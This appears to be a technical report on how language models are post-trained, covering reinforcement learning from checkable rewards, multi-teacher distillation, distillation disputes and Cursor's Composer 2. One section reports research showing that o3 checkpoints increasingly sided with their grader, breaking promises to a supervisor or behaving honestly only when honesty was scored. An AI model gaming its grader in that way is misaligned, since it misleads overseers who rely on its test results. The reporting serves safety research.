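Databricks trained a second version of KARL to identify a person or thing from scattered clues, a task where each answer is either right or wrong. The trained model solved, at least once, 37.2% of the questions that the starting model had failed all sixteen times. Databricks had removed these questions from the training data, so the model must have learned something elsewhere that carried over to them. A problem with no right attempts gives no training signal, but the model can still learn what it needs from easier problems, which weakens one argument for the selection view.

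The 37.2% is hard to interpret on its own, because the starting model would have solved some of the "unsolved" questions in a second set of attempts without any training. If the model answers a question correctly 5% of the time, it has a 44% chance of failing all sixteen attempts. In a new set of sixteen, it has a 56% chance of solving that question at least once.

Cursor found a similar pattern in Composer 2, which it built on Kimi K2.5. During reinforcement learning on coding tasks, the average score and the best-of-k score rose steadily on held-out tasks. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* presents this as a sign that training improved the model's coverage of correct solutions, as well as reweighting the ones it already had. The strength of this evidence depends on the size of k, because in Verma's run pass@16 rose too, and only pass@64 fell.

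Cai and colleagues tried to expand the range of problems a model could solve. They sampled each problem up to 256 times to find those the model rarely or never solved. A stronger model then wrote worked solutions to 20 of these, and the researchers fine-tuned the weaker model on the solutions before running ordinary GRPO. They repeated this cycle three times with each of five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Average pass@256 on three sets of maths problems rose 9.8 points from the starting models, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points.

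The second figure supports the selection view, at least for ordinary RLVR. The first shows that a model can become able to solve more problems, but the new material came from a teacher's solutions through supervised fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning made the model use it reliably. A developer who wants a model to solve problems it now always fails may need to supply some solutions from outside.

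### What changes in an answer

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, studied this question by intervening while a model writes. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO and no supervised fine-tuning, which raised its pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3% on 120 problems from AIME, an American maths competition. They then tried to get the same improvement from the base model without GRPO training.

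They first tried sharpening, a sampling method that makes a model's more probable responses even more probable. It added 2 to 4 points on an easier set of problems, where reinforcement learning had added about 13, and gave no consistent gain on AIME. If reinforcement learning only amplified the base model's most probable answers, sharpening should have worked about as well.

Next they ran both models side by side. The base model wrote the text, except where the two models' most probable next tokens differed. At those points, about 4% of the total, they used the trained model's token.

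| Who chooses the tokens | Pass@1 on AIME |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| Same opening, with the base model's own top choice wherever the two models differ | 14.7% |
| Base model, with the trained model's choice wherever the two differ | 18.4% |
| Trained model | 19.3% |

Borrowing 4% of the tokens recovered 90.5% of the gain, and the opening word alone recovered 35%. Zhang and colleagues cite other work that describes that word, "Alright", as a cue from Qwen3's training data. It apparently steers the base model towards a careful style of working that was already in that data, so this part of the gain is selection rather than new ability.

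The rest is harder to classify. The base model wrote 96% of the text, so it did most of the mathematics. But the tokens taken from the trained model changed what followed, and the average response grew from 3,248 tokens to 6,217. Simple rules for inserting words such as "Wait", which the trained model uses a lot, didn't reproduce the benefit, so reinforcement learning seems to have taught the model *when* to check its work or change its approach.

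Verma found a similar concentration using a different method. Over 2,048 tokens of mathematical text, the 5% of positions where the original model was least certain accounted for half of the total change in probabilities. Training changed almost nothing at positions where the model was already confident.

*Select and Improve* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning can lead a model to apply different strategies from its pre-training data to different problems. This is still selection, but it involves more than settling on one method, and it makes the variety of the pre-training data more important.

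The narrowing that Yue and colleagues described appeared here too. With 256 attempts, the trained model solved 61.4% of the AIME problems, while the mixture of the two models solved 67.5%. The mixture kept nearly all of the accuracy and more of the variety, so reinforcement learning as people usually run it seems to give up more variety than the gain requires. (The mixture is a research tool. It has to run both models for every token.)

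### Why the results disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from differences in k, the number of attempts. KARL's comparison stops at 16 attempts, while the studies that favour selection go to 64 or 256. At 16 attempts, the trained model was ahead in Verma's experiment and led by 40% to 30% in Zhang and colleagues', so a study that stops there can miss the base model overtaking it at higher k.

Lucky guesses can also inflate pass@k when k is very large. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model guessing at random would hit the right one at least once in 256 attempts about 23% of the time. The checking program looks only at the final number, so pass@256 can credit a base model with solutions it never found. Cai and colleagues mention studies that also examined the reasoning, and these were more favourable to the view that reinforcement learning adds new ability.

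The type of task probably matters more. Competition maths is short, and base models have read a great deal of it. KARL's tasks can take up to 200 steps, and small improvements compound over a long task. Suppose a task needs 30 correct decisions in a row, and training raises the success rate of each from 80% to 90%. (The figures are invented, and real decisions aren't independent.)

| | Each decision | Whole task, 1 attempt | 2 attempts | 16 attempts |
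|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80% | 0.12% | 0.25% | 2.0% |
| After training | 90% | 4.2% | 8.3% | 50% |

Two attempts by the trained model now beat sixteen by the starting model, although training taught it no decision that it couldn't already make. KARL's results may have the same explanation. Whether to call this a new ability then depends partly on how the term is defined. The starting model could in principle have finished the task, but a user might have had to wait for hundreds of attempts and recognise the right one.

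Databricks' own tests suggest that, for the model trained to find people and things, most of the gain came from better decisions about what to keep in its notes. This skill matters little in a one-page maths problem, but here the model periodically summarises its search history to save space. The untrained model scored 0.44 on this task. Using the trained model only to write the summaries raised the score to 0.54, using it only to search raised it to 0.46, and using it for both raised it to 0.57.

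Training length also matters. In Du and colleagues' small model, about 86% of the strengthening of internal features happened in the first 50 steps, when the model was mostly learning the format. When the researchers later continued training for 2,000 steps, accuracy under lenient marking rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. Verma trained for 200 steps and notes not having tested much longer runs on more varied problems. Other researchers have reported that such runs do extend what a model can solve.

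The selection view therefore describes short RLVR runs on maths fairly well. It is much less certain for long runs and for work with tools, where a result at k = 16 is not enough to confirm or reject it. None of these studies shows reinforcement learning alone producing a solution when the starting model had none of its components, and it is difficult to see how it could, given the GRPO formula.

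### Models that side with their grader

A model trained with a checking program can earn reward by doing what its developers intended, or by working out what the program checks for and supplying that. As long as the program rewards the intended behaviour, both approaches produce the same outputs and earn the same reward, so training can't favour one over the other.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. The team, from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI, calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. They measured this by changing the belief:

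1. They trained one copy of a model on synthetic documents which state that the grader prefers one coding style and that users prefer another.
2. They trained a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies ordinary coding tasks and counted how often each style appeared.

A model that serves its users should follow the users' supposed preference in both cases, and a reward-seeker should follow the grader's. The researchers used documents rather than a line in the prompt because a capable model may recognise the line as a test. They gave the grader and a second party conflicting preferences because a model given only the grader's preference might reasonably assume that users share it. To check the method, they trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. In a test on short programming tasks,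 the method correctly identified whom each model was trained to please.

They then applied it to checkpoints of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, from a reinforcement learning run aimed at capabilities, with no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the checkpoints sided with the grader more as training went on. The results changed comparatively little when the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and the leadership. This suggests that training had not simply made the model easier to influence with documents.

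Another test involved honesty. The model could complete its task only by breaking a promise it had made to a supervisor. The figures measure how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The 87% is close to the late checkpoint's rate before it read any documents, so the documents didn't cause it to break promises. The 9% may be more worrying, because a developer who tested only that copy would see a fairly honest model and miss that its honesty depended on what it thought would score well.

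Training gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to cheat on tests for reward strengthened its tendency to shift towards the grader's preference. The average shift was 33 percentage points in the original model and 86 in the version trained to cheat.

Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they measured. The trend varied between tests, and the o3 checkpoints differ from the model OpenAI released. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a first attempt to repeat the work on another model, compared Olmo 3 before and after its RLVR stage and did not find the effect. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning was presumably much smaller in scale than o3's, so both results could be right, but for now the evidence of growth during training comes from a single run.

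Reward-seeking could help to explain why reasoning training reduced the benefit of alignment documents in OpenAI's experiments, even though that training did not contradict the documents. A model that learns to predict what the grader will reward may rely less on earlier training documents about how AI systems behave. Nobody has tested this connection.

### Why the trait might spread

Guessing what the grader will reward can work in every training environment, whereas a trick that works in only one environment earns rewards only there. If a developer spreads the same amount of training over 100 environments instead of 10, each such trick gets a tenth as much reinforcement, while guessing what the grader will reward gets about as much as before.

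*Physics of RL* turns this idea into a toy mathematical model. In the model, enough variety in training makes reasoning about reward dominant by the end, even if it is very rare at the start. The rarer it is at the start, the more variety is needed, and this relationship is roughly a straight line on log-log axes.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops a more general framework, trait selection decomposition. It quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and the researchers checked it on real training runs. It also predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking. That would be an uncomfortable trade-off, because more varied training is also the usual remedy for a model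 that learns narrow tricks.

The direction in which reinforcement learning pushes a model depends on what developers reward. OpenAI reported in 2026 that reinforcement learning that rewards traits such as truthfulness in realistic scenarios improves behaviour on several alignment tests. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) reproduces the main results on the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B, including in subject areas left out of training, but reports much weaker results on other models.

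A reward-seeking model that recognised alignment tests would also score better on them. Running Højmark and colleagues' experiment on a model trained this way would help to show whether it had become more truthful or had learned that graders reward truthfulness.

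## How current recipes repeat, split and merge the stages

Few recent models have gone through supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and RLVR once each in that order. Developers repeat stages and run several side by side. Some discard a trained checkpoint and keep only the answers it generated.

### What counts as a stage

The data, the objective (the loss or reward) and the starting checkpoint can all change between one stage and the next. The checkpoint is the most useful marker of a stage boundary in this report, because it is a file that one organisation can hand to another. New data alone is a poor marker, because developers adjust the mixture many times within a single run. A new objective isn't much better, because mid-training uses the same loss as pre-training, and supervised fine-tuning differs mainly in which tokens count towards the loss.

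For Tülu 3, released in 2024, the Allen Institute applied supervised fine-tuning, DPO and RLVR in sequence to Meta's Llama 3.1 base models, starting each step from the previous checkpoint. Meta's own recipe for Llama 3, from the same year, repeated supervised fine-tuning and DPO over six rounds. Each round used new human judgements and new examples written by the latest models.

DeepSeek's R1, from January 2025, fits less well. DeepSeek trained it in five steps:

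1. It fine-tuned its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, on a few thousand worked solutions.
2. It trained the result with GRPO, mostly on problems with checkable answers.
3. It had this model write many solutions and kept about 600,000 good ones, then added about 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions and other tasks.
4. It went back to DeepSeek-V3-Base and fine-tuned it on all 800,000 examples.
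5. It ran reinforcement learning again, with checkable rewards for reasoning and reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness.

R1 learned from the answers of the step 2 model but doesn't contain its weights. A new model can therefore start from an earlier model's weights or train on its outputs, and training on outputs is called distillation. Step 5 also merges preference tuning with RLVR.

Other recipes branch into several models. The Allen Institute used one Olmo 3 base model to make a "Think" model that reasons at length, an "Instruct" model that answers directly, and a research version that went straight to reinforcement learning. Z.ai, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, split reinforcement learning for GLM-5 in 2026 into stages, training first on reasoning, then on tool use, then on general requests. Later stages can weaken what earlier ones taught, so Z.ai used checkpoints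 from the earlier stages as teachers to restore lost skills.

### Training specialists and merging them

Several developers now avoid a long sequence by training specialists separately and combining them at the end. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, describes a method called multi-teacher on-policy distillation:

1. Xiaomi fine-tunes the base model on a broad set of examples.
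2. From copies of that checkpoint, it trains specialists with reinforcement learning in areas such as maths, coding, search and safety.
3. It trains a student, which also starts from the fine-tuned checkpoint. The student answers prompts from every area, and the specialist for that area computes the probability it would have given to each token the student wrote.

"On-policy" means that the student learns from its own responses. The advantage of the token yₜ, in a response to prompt x, is

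Aₜ = ln π_teacher(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) − ln π_student(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Training makes a token more likely if the specialist gives it a higher probability than the student does, and less likely if it gives it a lower one. Suppose the student has to work out 17 × 6 and writes "60 + 48 = 108", when the second number should be 42. These probabilities are invented:

| Token the student wrote | Student's probability | Maths specialist's probability | Advantage |
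|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.80 | 0.90 | +0.12 |
| + | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 48 | 0.30 | 0.01 | −3.40 |
| = | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| 108 | 0.90 | 0.92 | +0.02 |

The large negative advantage falls on the mistake itself. The final answer, 108, is wrong, but it is the correct sum of 60 and 48, so the specialist gives it a high probability. A program that checks answers would only mark the result wrong. If two of eight attempts were right, GRPO would give all five tokens here the same advantage, −0.58.

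Averaging these advantages over the student's responses and reversing the sign gives the KL divergence of the student from the specialist. RLHF uses this divergence as a penalty, but here it is the loss. Researchers call it the *reverse* KL because it averages over the student's text. Fine-tuning on a specialist's answers averages over the specialist's text instead, so it doesn't train the student to continue from its own mistakes.

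### Sampled tokens or the whole vocabulary

The calculation above uses only the token that the student happened to write. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a version that compares the two models' probabilities for every possible token at each position. Suppose that, where the student wrote 48, the probabilities were:

| Possible token | Student | Specialist |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | 0.60 | 0.97 |
| 48 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
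| a third token | 0.10 | 0.02 |

The reverse KL at this position is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.97) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.01) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.02), or 0.89. The sampled version gives the same value on average, but a single response gives −0.48, +3.40 or +1.61, depending on which token the student samples. These three values are the advantages with their signs reversed.

DeepSeek chose the full comparison because it found the sampled version noisy and often unstable, but NVIDIA reached the opposite conclusion. Its *Nemotron 3 Ultra* report says that matching more of the distribution never improved results in preliminary tests and worsened them on some tasks with tools. NVIDIA suspects that a specialist's full distribution is unreliable when the student has written something the specialist never would.

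For V4, DeepSeek trained more than ten specialist models, each by fine-tuning and then GRPO, and merged them. The merging replaced the single stage of mixed reinforcement learning used for its previous model, V3.2. For tasks that no program can check, DeepSeek also dropped the separate reward model. Instead, the model in training scores its own answers against written criteria, and reinforcement learning improves both its answers and its scoring. This needs few human annotations, though a model that judges its own answers might miss the kinds of mistakes it tends to make.

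The method has spread quickly. *Motif 3* (2026) describes merging seven specialists without rewards from checking programs, whereas Xiaomi adds such rewards to the specialists' signal by default. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lists two more adopters, Nemotron-Cascade 2 and KAT-Coder-V2.

### How much of the specialists' skill survives

In *MOPD*, Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared ways of combining skills in maths, instruction following and software engineering. They started every method from the same fine-tuned version of Qwen3-30B-A3B. On their scale, 0 is that starting model's score and 1 is the separate specialists' score.

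| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Multi-teacher on-policy distillation | 0.94 |
| Reinforcement learning on all three areas at once | 0.88 |
| Adding the specialists' weight changes together | 0.86 |
| Fine-tuning on the specialists' answers | 0.82 |
| Reinforcement learning on one area after another | 0.78 |
| Averaging the specialists' weights | 0.33 |

The model trained on one area after another got worse at maths while it trained on software engineering, and it finished with only 57% of the maths specialist model's gain. Z.ai tried to correct the same weakness in GLM-5.

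The lead over mixed reinforcement learning is less certain. Nearly two thirds of it comes from SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, where the scores were 50.4% and 48.8%. The difference is 8 tasks out of 500, each attempted once, so it could easily be chance.

In MiMo-V2-Flash, a model with 309 billion parameters, the student matched or slightly beat its specialist teachers in maths and coding. On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, its score rose only from 42.5% to 45.4%, while the best teacher scored 51.7%. Its creative writing score fell from 90.1% to 86.2%. When Ma and colleagues later reported results for the same model, they included only tests whose teachers were trained with reinforcement learning, which excluded BrowseComp and creative writing.

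NVIDIA gives a similarly mixed picture after two rounds of distillation from more than ten specialists:

| Test | Before | After | Specialist | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench 2.0, command-line tasks | 44.5 | 54.0 | 50.0 | 173% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 65.8 | 71.7 | 72.5 | 88% |
| BrowseComp | 31.0 | 44.4 | 51.0 | 67% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | 25.6 | 26.7 | 32.1 | 17% |

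NVIDIA attributes the result in the last row to the reasoning specialist's training on a large set of new solutions that the student never saw. On-policy distillation can only score what the student writes, so it gives little help with lines of reasoning the student rarely produces. RLVR similarly gives little help with problems the model never solves.

### Separate teams, shared starting point

Ma and colleagues point out that the method also lets teams work at the same time, each with its own rewards, algorithm and settings. If a run fails, only that team has to restart, whereas a failure in a mixed run forces every team to start again. NVIDIA adds that a mixed run with many kinds of task leaves few examples of each in any one batch, which weakens the training signal for all of them.

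Ma and colleagues also report that the student needed about 30,000 responses to catch up in software engineering, compared with at least 150,000 in the mixed run. The 30,000 figure covers only the merger, and the software specialist had already trained on about 150,000 responses.

The teams can't be fully independent, however. When Ma and colleagues replaced their maths specialist with Qwen3-235B-A22B, a much larger model that is better at maths, the student's average maths score fell below its starting level. In a variant that compared the 64 most probable tokens, the score fell below 1%. The larger model's probabilities were too different from the student's to be useful token by token.

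NVIDIA ran into this problem because its teams had fine-tuned many of their specialists on different data. It first had to fine-tune the student briefly on examples like the specialists' own, which raised the score after distillation from 35.3 to 46.7 on GDPval, a test of office work. Training specialists separately with reinforcement learning seems to work well when they start from the same fine-tuned model, and to require an extra step like this one when they don't.

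Splitting the work this way also makes safety one team's job. Only one specialist scores each response, so the safety specialist doesn't score answers to ordinary coding prompts. A safety specialist trained only on chats could fail to cover tool use, as Claude 4's safety training did. NVIDIA trained one of its specialists on tool-use tasks that required it to ignore malicious instructions hidden in the documents it read.

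Some developers don't merge stages this way. Olmo 3's main branches go through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and RLVR in order. Microsoft AI (2026) trained MAI-Thinking-1, a trillion-parameter reasoning model, without distilling any other company's models. But Microsoft describes self-distillation during reinforcement learning, as Bouchard notes in *What Did Microsoft's MAI Model Actually Train On?*, so its claim is only about outside teachers.

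### Contributors missing from the name

Microsoft's claim is worth making because models are so often trained on the output of another organisation's model. Alongside R1, DeepSeek released six smaller models called R1-Distill. Four started from Qwen models trained by Alibaba, and two from Llama models trained by Meta. DeepSeek fine-tuned all six on the 800,000 examples from R1's training and ran no reinforcement learning on them. Their full names include Qwen or Llama, but people often called them "DeepSeek R1".

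The distilled models still benefited from reinforcement learning, because a model trained with it wrote most of their training examples. DeepSeek also ran reinforcement learning directly on a Qwen base model with 32 billion parameters, and found that learning from a stronger model's solutions worked much better for a small model. The directly trained model solved 47.0% of the problems from the 2024 AIME, while the distilled model of the same size solved 72.6%.

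Models from other organisations can also contribute to preference data, as OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and two of Alibaba's Qwen models did for Olmo 3. Blank and colleagues could trace much of Olmo 3's sycophancy to the Qwen preference pairs because the Allen Institute publishes its data.

NVIDIA's report is unusually open about this too. These are some of the outside contributions to Nemotron 3 Ultra's supervised fine-tuning:

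| Training material | Model that wrote the responses | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| 3.7 million maths solutions | DeepSeek-V3.2 and a variant of it | DeepSeek |
| 3.5 million solutions to competitive coding problems | gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI |
| About 370,000 command-line conversations | DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek |
| Chat answers | GLM-5 | Z.ai |
| Fixes for software bugs | MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3-Coder | MiniMax and Alibaba |

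Nemotron's reasoning specialist learned from solutions that came largely from DeepSeek-V4-Pro. DeepSeek therefore influenced the finished model both through that model's own fine-tuning examples and, more weakly, through the specialist, which NVIDIA trained itself.

### The disputes over closed models

All the outside models in that table are open-weight, so NVIDIA could run them itself. Distilling a closed model is more limited because on-policy distillation needs the teacher's probabilities for text that the student wrote, and closed services don't normally provide these. A company can still fine-tune on a closed model's answers or use it to judge other answers, but the model's owner may forbid this.

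In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of illicitly distilling Claude. According to Anthropic, they held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, breaking its terms of service and regional restrictions. Anthropic called distillation itself a legitimate method and said that leading companies routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. It also warned that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards.

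On 8 September the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI made a broader accusation in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They named the same three companies along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai, and described distillation as the core of these companies' strategy. They alleged, for example, that Moonshot had used data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. The agencies advised American companies to share intelligence and to subtly alter their models' responses to suspected distillers.

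More accusations followed that month. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a second-hand summary, reports that Anthropic included Xiaomi in its new list and attributed 151 million exchanges to a single Alibaba campaign. On 30 September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of distilling its models on a wide scale (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026).

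The Chinese government rejected the US agencies' claims. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, attributed China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength" (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). The commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and without legal basis (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, accused Washington of a double standard, and promised countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese companies.

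DeepSeek had already answered a similar charge about R1 in exchanges with reviewers, which *Nature* published alongside the R1 paper in September 2025. Its researchers denied copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that their base model had been trained on web pages containing text from such models.

Both governments accept distillation as a normal technique, so they disagree about whether the companies had permission and what they did. The American claims about access are specific, but the number of exchanges doesn't show how much of a model's ability came from them. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't measure how far China's AI sector depends on distillation.

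Some details in the advisory are also puzzling. The agencies list Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled for R1 and V3 by mid-2025, but Anthropic released it in September 2025, eight months after R1. The agencies may mean later versions of DeepSeek's models. Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download.

Nemotron 3 Ultra learned from models made by DeepSeek, Z.ai, MiniMax and Alibaba, all of which the agencies accuse. If the agencies are right, some of what those companies took from Claude or GPT could also have reached NVIDIA's model, and NVIDIA's list of sources wouldn't show it.

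## Who supplies which stage: common arrangements and the case of Cursor's Composer

NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Ultra itself, but took many of its training examples from other companies' models. Other developers may also get the starting weights, the reward model or the computers that run the training from outsiders.

### Six arrangements

The table lists who supplied each ingredient of six models. A dash means that the developer added nothing at that stage.

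| Model | Base model | Continued pre-training | SFT data | Preference data or reward model | RL | Hosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | OpenAI | – | Hired contractors | Hired contractors | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Olmo 3 | Allen Institute | – | Allen Institute, published | Responses from Qwen and other models, some judged by GPT-4.1 | Allen Institute | Anyone with the weights |
| R1-Distill-Qwen | Alibaba | – | DeepSeek's R1 | – | – | Anyone with the weights |
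| KARL | Z.ai | – | – | – | Databricks | Databricks |
| Rufus-Air | Z.ai | – | Amazon | Skywork's reward model | Amazon | Amazon |
| Composer 2 | Moonshot | Cursor | Cursor | Cursor's own rewards | Cursor, with Fireworks AI | Fireworks AI |

OpenAI and the Allen Institute both ran every stage. OpenAI paid outsiders for the human work and kept the weights and data private, as closed laboratories usually do. The Allen Institute publishes its data, so anyone can see which outside models were used to produce it.

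KARL and Rufus-Air both come from the GLM-4.5-Air family but started at different points. For KARL, Databricks took the finished assistant, which could already follow instructions and use tools, and added reinforcement learning for searching documents. For Rufus-Air, Amazon took the base version and had to supply all of the post-training. That is much more work, but it let Amazon decide what the assistant would learn and in which order.

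Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI agents, also continued pre-training its starting model, and this changed the model's knowledge. Continued pre-training mainly makes sense for a company with a lot of relevant text and enough computing power to train on it.

### American products on Chinese weights

Three American companies, Databricks, Amazon and Cursor, started from Chinese open weights. Tunguz, an investor, considers Cursor's choice practical rather than ideological. He expects American companies to use the best open model even if it is Chinese. He also lists American efforts to change this, including NVIDIA's commitment to spend $26 billion on open models over five years. He notes that Olmo 3 matches Qwen 3 on maths benchmarks after training on about a sixth as much data.

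Three cases show that large American companies do this, but not how common it is. Counting derived models on Hugging Face, where most developers publish open weights, wouldn't settle the question either. Uploaders there can name the model they started from, but models whose weights are kept private, such as Composer, don't appear. A count also treats a hobbyist's experiment the same as a product with a million users, and it usually leaves out models used only to generate training examples.

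### Why Cursor wanted its own model

Cursor's editor lets customers choose between models, including those of Anthropic and OpenAI, which sell competing coding tools. This puts Cursor at a disadvantage, according to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026), because it pays for every request it sends to these companies, while they can subsidise their own products. Cursor reportedly estimated that a $200 monthly subscription to Anthropic's Claude Code could use about $5,000 worth of computing. Cursor had more than a million daily users and about 50,000 business customers at the time, according to Bloomberg figures cited by The Decoder.

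A specialised model gave Cursor an alternative. Composer 2 launched at $0.50 per million input tokens, a tenth of the price of Claude Opus 4.6. Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger said that it wouldn't help with taxes or write poems. Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, a podcast with staff from Cursor and Fireworks, argues that a model's weights have a finite capacity, and that a developer can use all of it for software engineering. The argument is plausible, but Composer 2 started from a general model, so some of that capacity was already in use.

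### Choosing Kimi K2.5 and continuing its pre-training

According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, Cursor chose Kimi K2.5 as its starting model, based partly on its own tests. These covered programming knowledge, state tracking (roughly, following how things change over a sequence of steps) and perplexity on Cursor's private code. Perplexity is e raised to the cross-entropy loss, and lower is better. Cursor also considered how efficiently each model would run.

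Cursor then trained the model further in three phases:

1. Most of the computation went on next-token prediction over a large mixture of text, mainly code, in sequences of 32,000 tokens.
2. A shorter phase extended the sequences to 256,000 tokens, so that the model could handle long sessions.
3. A brief round of supervised fine-tuning covered selected coding tasks.

Cursor counts all three as continued pre-training, although the third is SFT in the terminology used here. During the run, the loss on Cursor's own code fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the amount of training. Each doubling of the training therefore lowered the loss by about the same amount, so each further reduction of that size took twice as much additional training as the one before.

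In the same stage, Cursor trained extra layers to predict several tokens ahead. The main model checks these predictions, which is faster than producing each token from scratch. Cursor trained these layers to match the main model's probabilities, a small case of a model serving as its own teacher.

### Loss before reinforcement learning, reward after it

Lower loss on code would be of little use to Cursor if it didn't make the finished agent better. To test the connection, Cursor ran an experiment on a much smaller model, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B:

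1. It continued the model's pre-training with three different amounts of computation, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale.
2. It fine-tuned each of the three checkpoints on a small set of examples and measured the loss.
3. It put each one through an identical reinforcement learning run and compared the rewards after a fixed number of steps.

The checkpoints with lower loss received higher rewards. This is better evidence than a comparison of unrelated models, because only the amount of continued pre-training differed. The result is also useful because measuring loss takes far less compute than a reinforcement learning run.

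A plausible explanation for this result is that a model trained with GRPO or a similar algorithm learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. If better knowledge of code raises the model's success rate from 1% to 5%, the share of groups in which all eight attempts fail drops from 92% to 66%.

But Cursor compared only three checkpoints. Loss and the amount of training also changed together, so the experiment can't show that the loss itself matters. And because Cursor compared rewards after a fixed number of steps, the better checkpoints may only have learned faster, without being able to reach a higher maximum reward.

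### Reinforcement learning inside a copy of the product

Cursor wanted the training tasks to be as close as possible to what customers do, so it ran a copy of its production software and gave the model the same tools to edit files, search code and run commands. Each attempt ran in its own virtual machine. The model made several attempts at each task and never trained on the same task twice. Later in the run, Cursor chose harder tasks more often.

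The main reward depended on whether the code was correct, concise and well engineered. Cursor added smaller rewards for style and communication, and penalties for habits that annoy users, such as writing a to-do list and leaving it unfinished. It also watched for new habits and introduced extra rewards to correct them. At one point the model began to leave long passages of its reasoning in code comments, and at another it used no tool except the command line.

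Another penalty discouraged wasted effort:

C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

Here x is a weighted total of the tokens, tool calls and turns in an attempt, and k and q set the shape of the curve. With invented values of 1 for k and 0.5 for q, the formula becomes 2 × (√(1 + x) − 1). Going from 0 to 3 units of effort then adds 2 points to the penalty, but going from 96 to 99 adds only 0.3. Training therefore pushes the model strongly to finish easy tasks quickly, but only weakly to give up on a hard one after a long effort.

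Long sessions also exceed what the model can read at once, so it periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. Every token the model produces in a session, including those in the summaries, gets the same final reward. A summary that loses an important detail tends to lead to failure, so training makes such summaries less likely.

### What Fireworks supplied

Reinforcement learning alternates between generating attempts and updating the weights. Cursor ran the updates, while Fireworks AI, a company that hosts open-weight models for customers, ran the model that generated the attempts.

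The two companies had to keep their copies of the model synchronised. At one byte per parameter, K2.5 takes up about a terabyte, and Cursor had to send new weights after every training step. Because reinforcement learning changes the weights only slightly each time, Cursor sent compressed differences of a few gigabytes. Clusters in the United States and Europe downloaded them and rebuilt the model.

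Another problem was that K2.5 sends each token to a few of its experts, and a tiny rounding difference could make Fireworks' copy choose different experts from Cursor's. The training algorithm would then use probabilities that didn't match the ones that had produced the text. To prevent this, Fireworks' software returned the list of experts used for every token, and Cursor's software used the same ones, replacing only a few implausible choices.

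Hosting can therefore be part of the training rather than something that happens afterwards. Fireworks chose neither the tasks nor the rewards, but Cursor's run depended on its service. (Cursor designed the run to survive interruptions, and parts of the system did go down during training without stopping it.)

### How far Composer 2 moved from Kimi K2.5

Cursor tested both models with its own software, and also listed the scores that Moonshot had published for K2.5.

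| Test | Kimi K2.5, tested by Cursor | Kimi K2.5, reported by Moonshot | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | – | 61.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 50.8 | 61.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.0 | 73.7 |

On SWE-bench Multilingual, a test made of real software bugs in several programming languages, Composer 2 beats K2.5 by 8.6 points in Cursor's setup but by 0.7 when compared with the score Moonshot reported for K2.5. Composer 2 was trained with Cursor's tools and K2.5 wasn't, so some of the gain probably comes from familiarity with those tools. Cursor itself describes the two models as similar on this test. The improvement on Terminal-Bench holds under either comparison.

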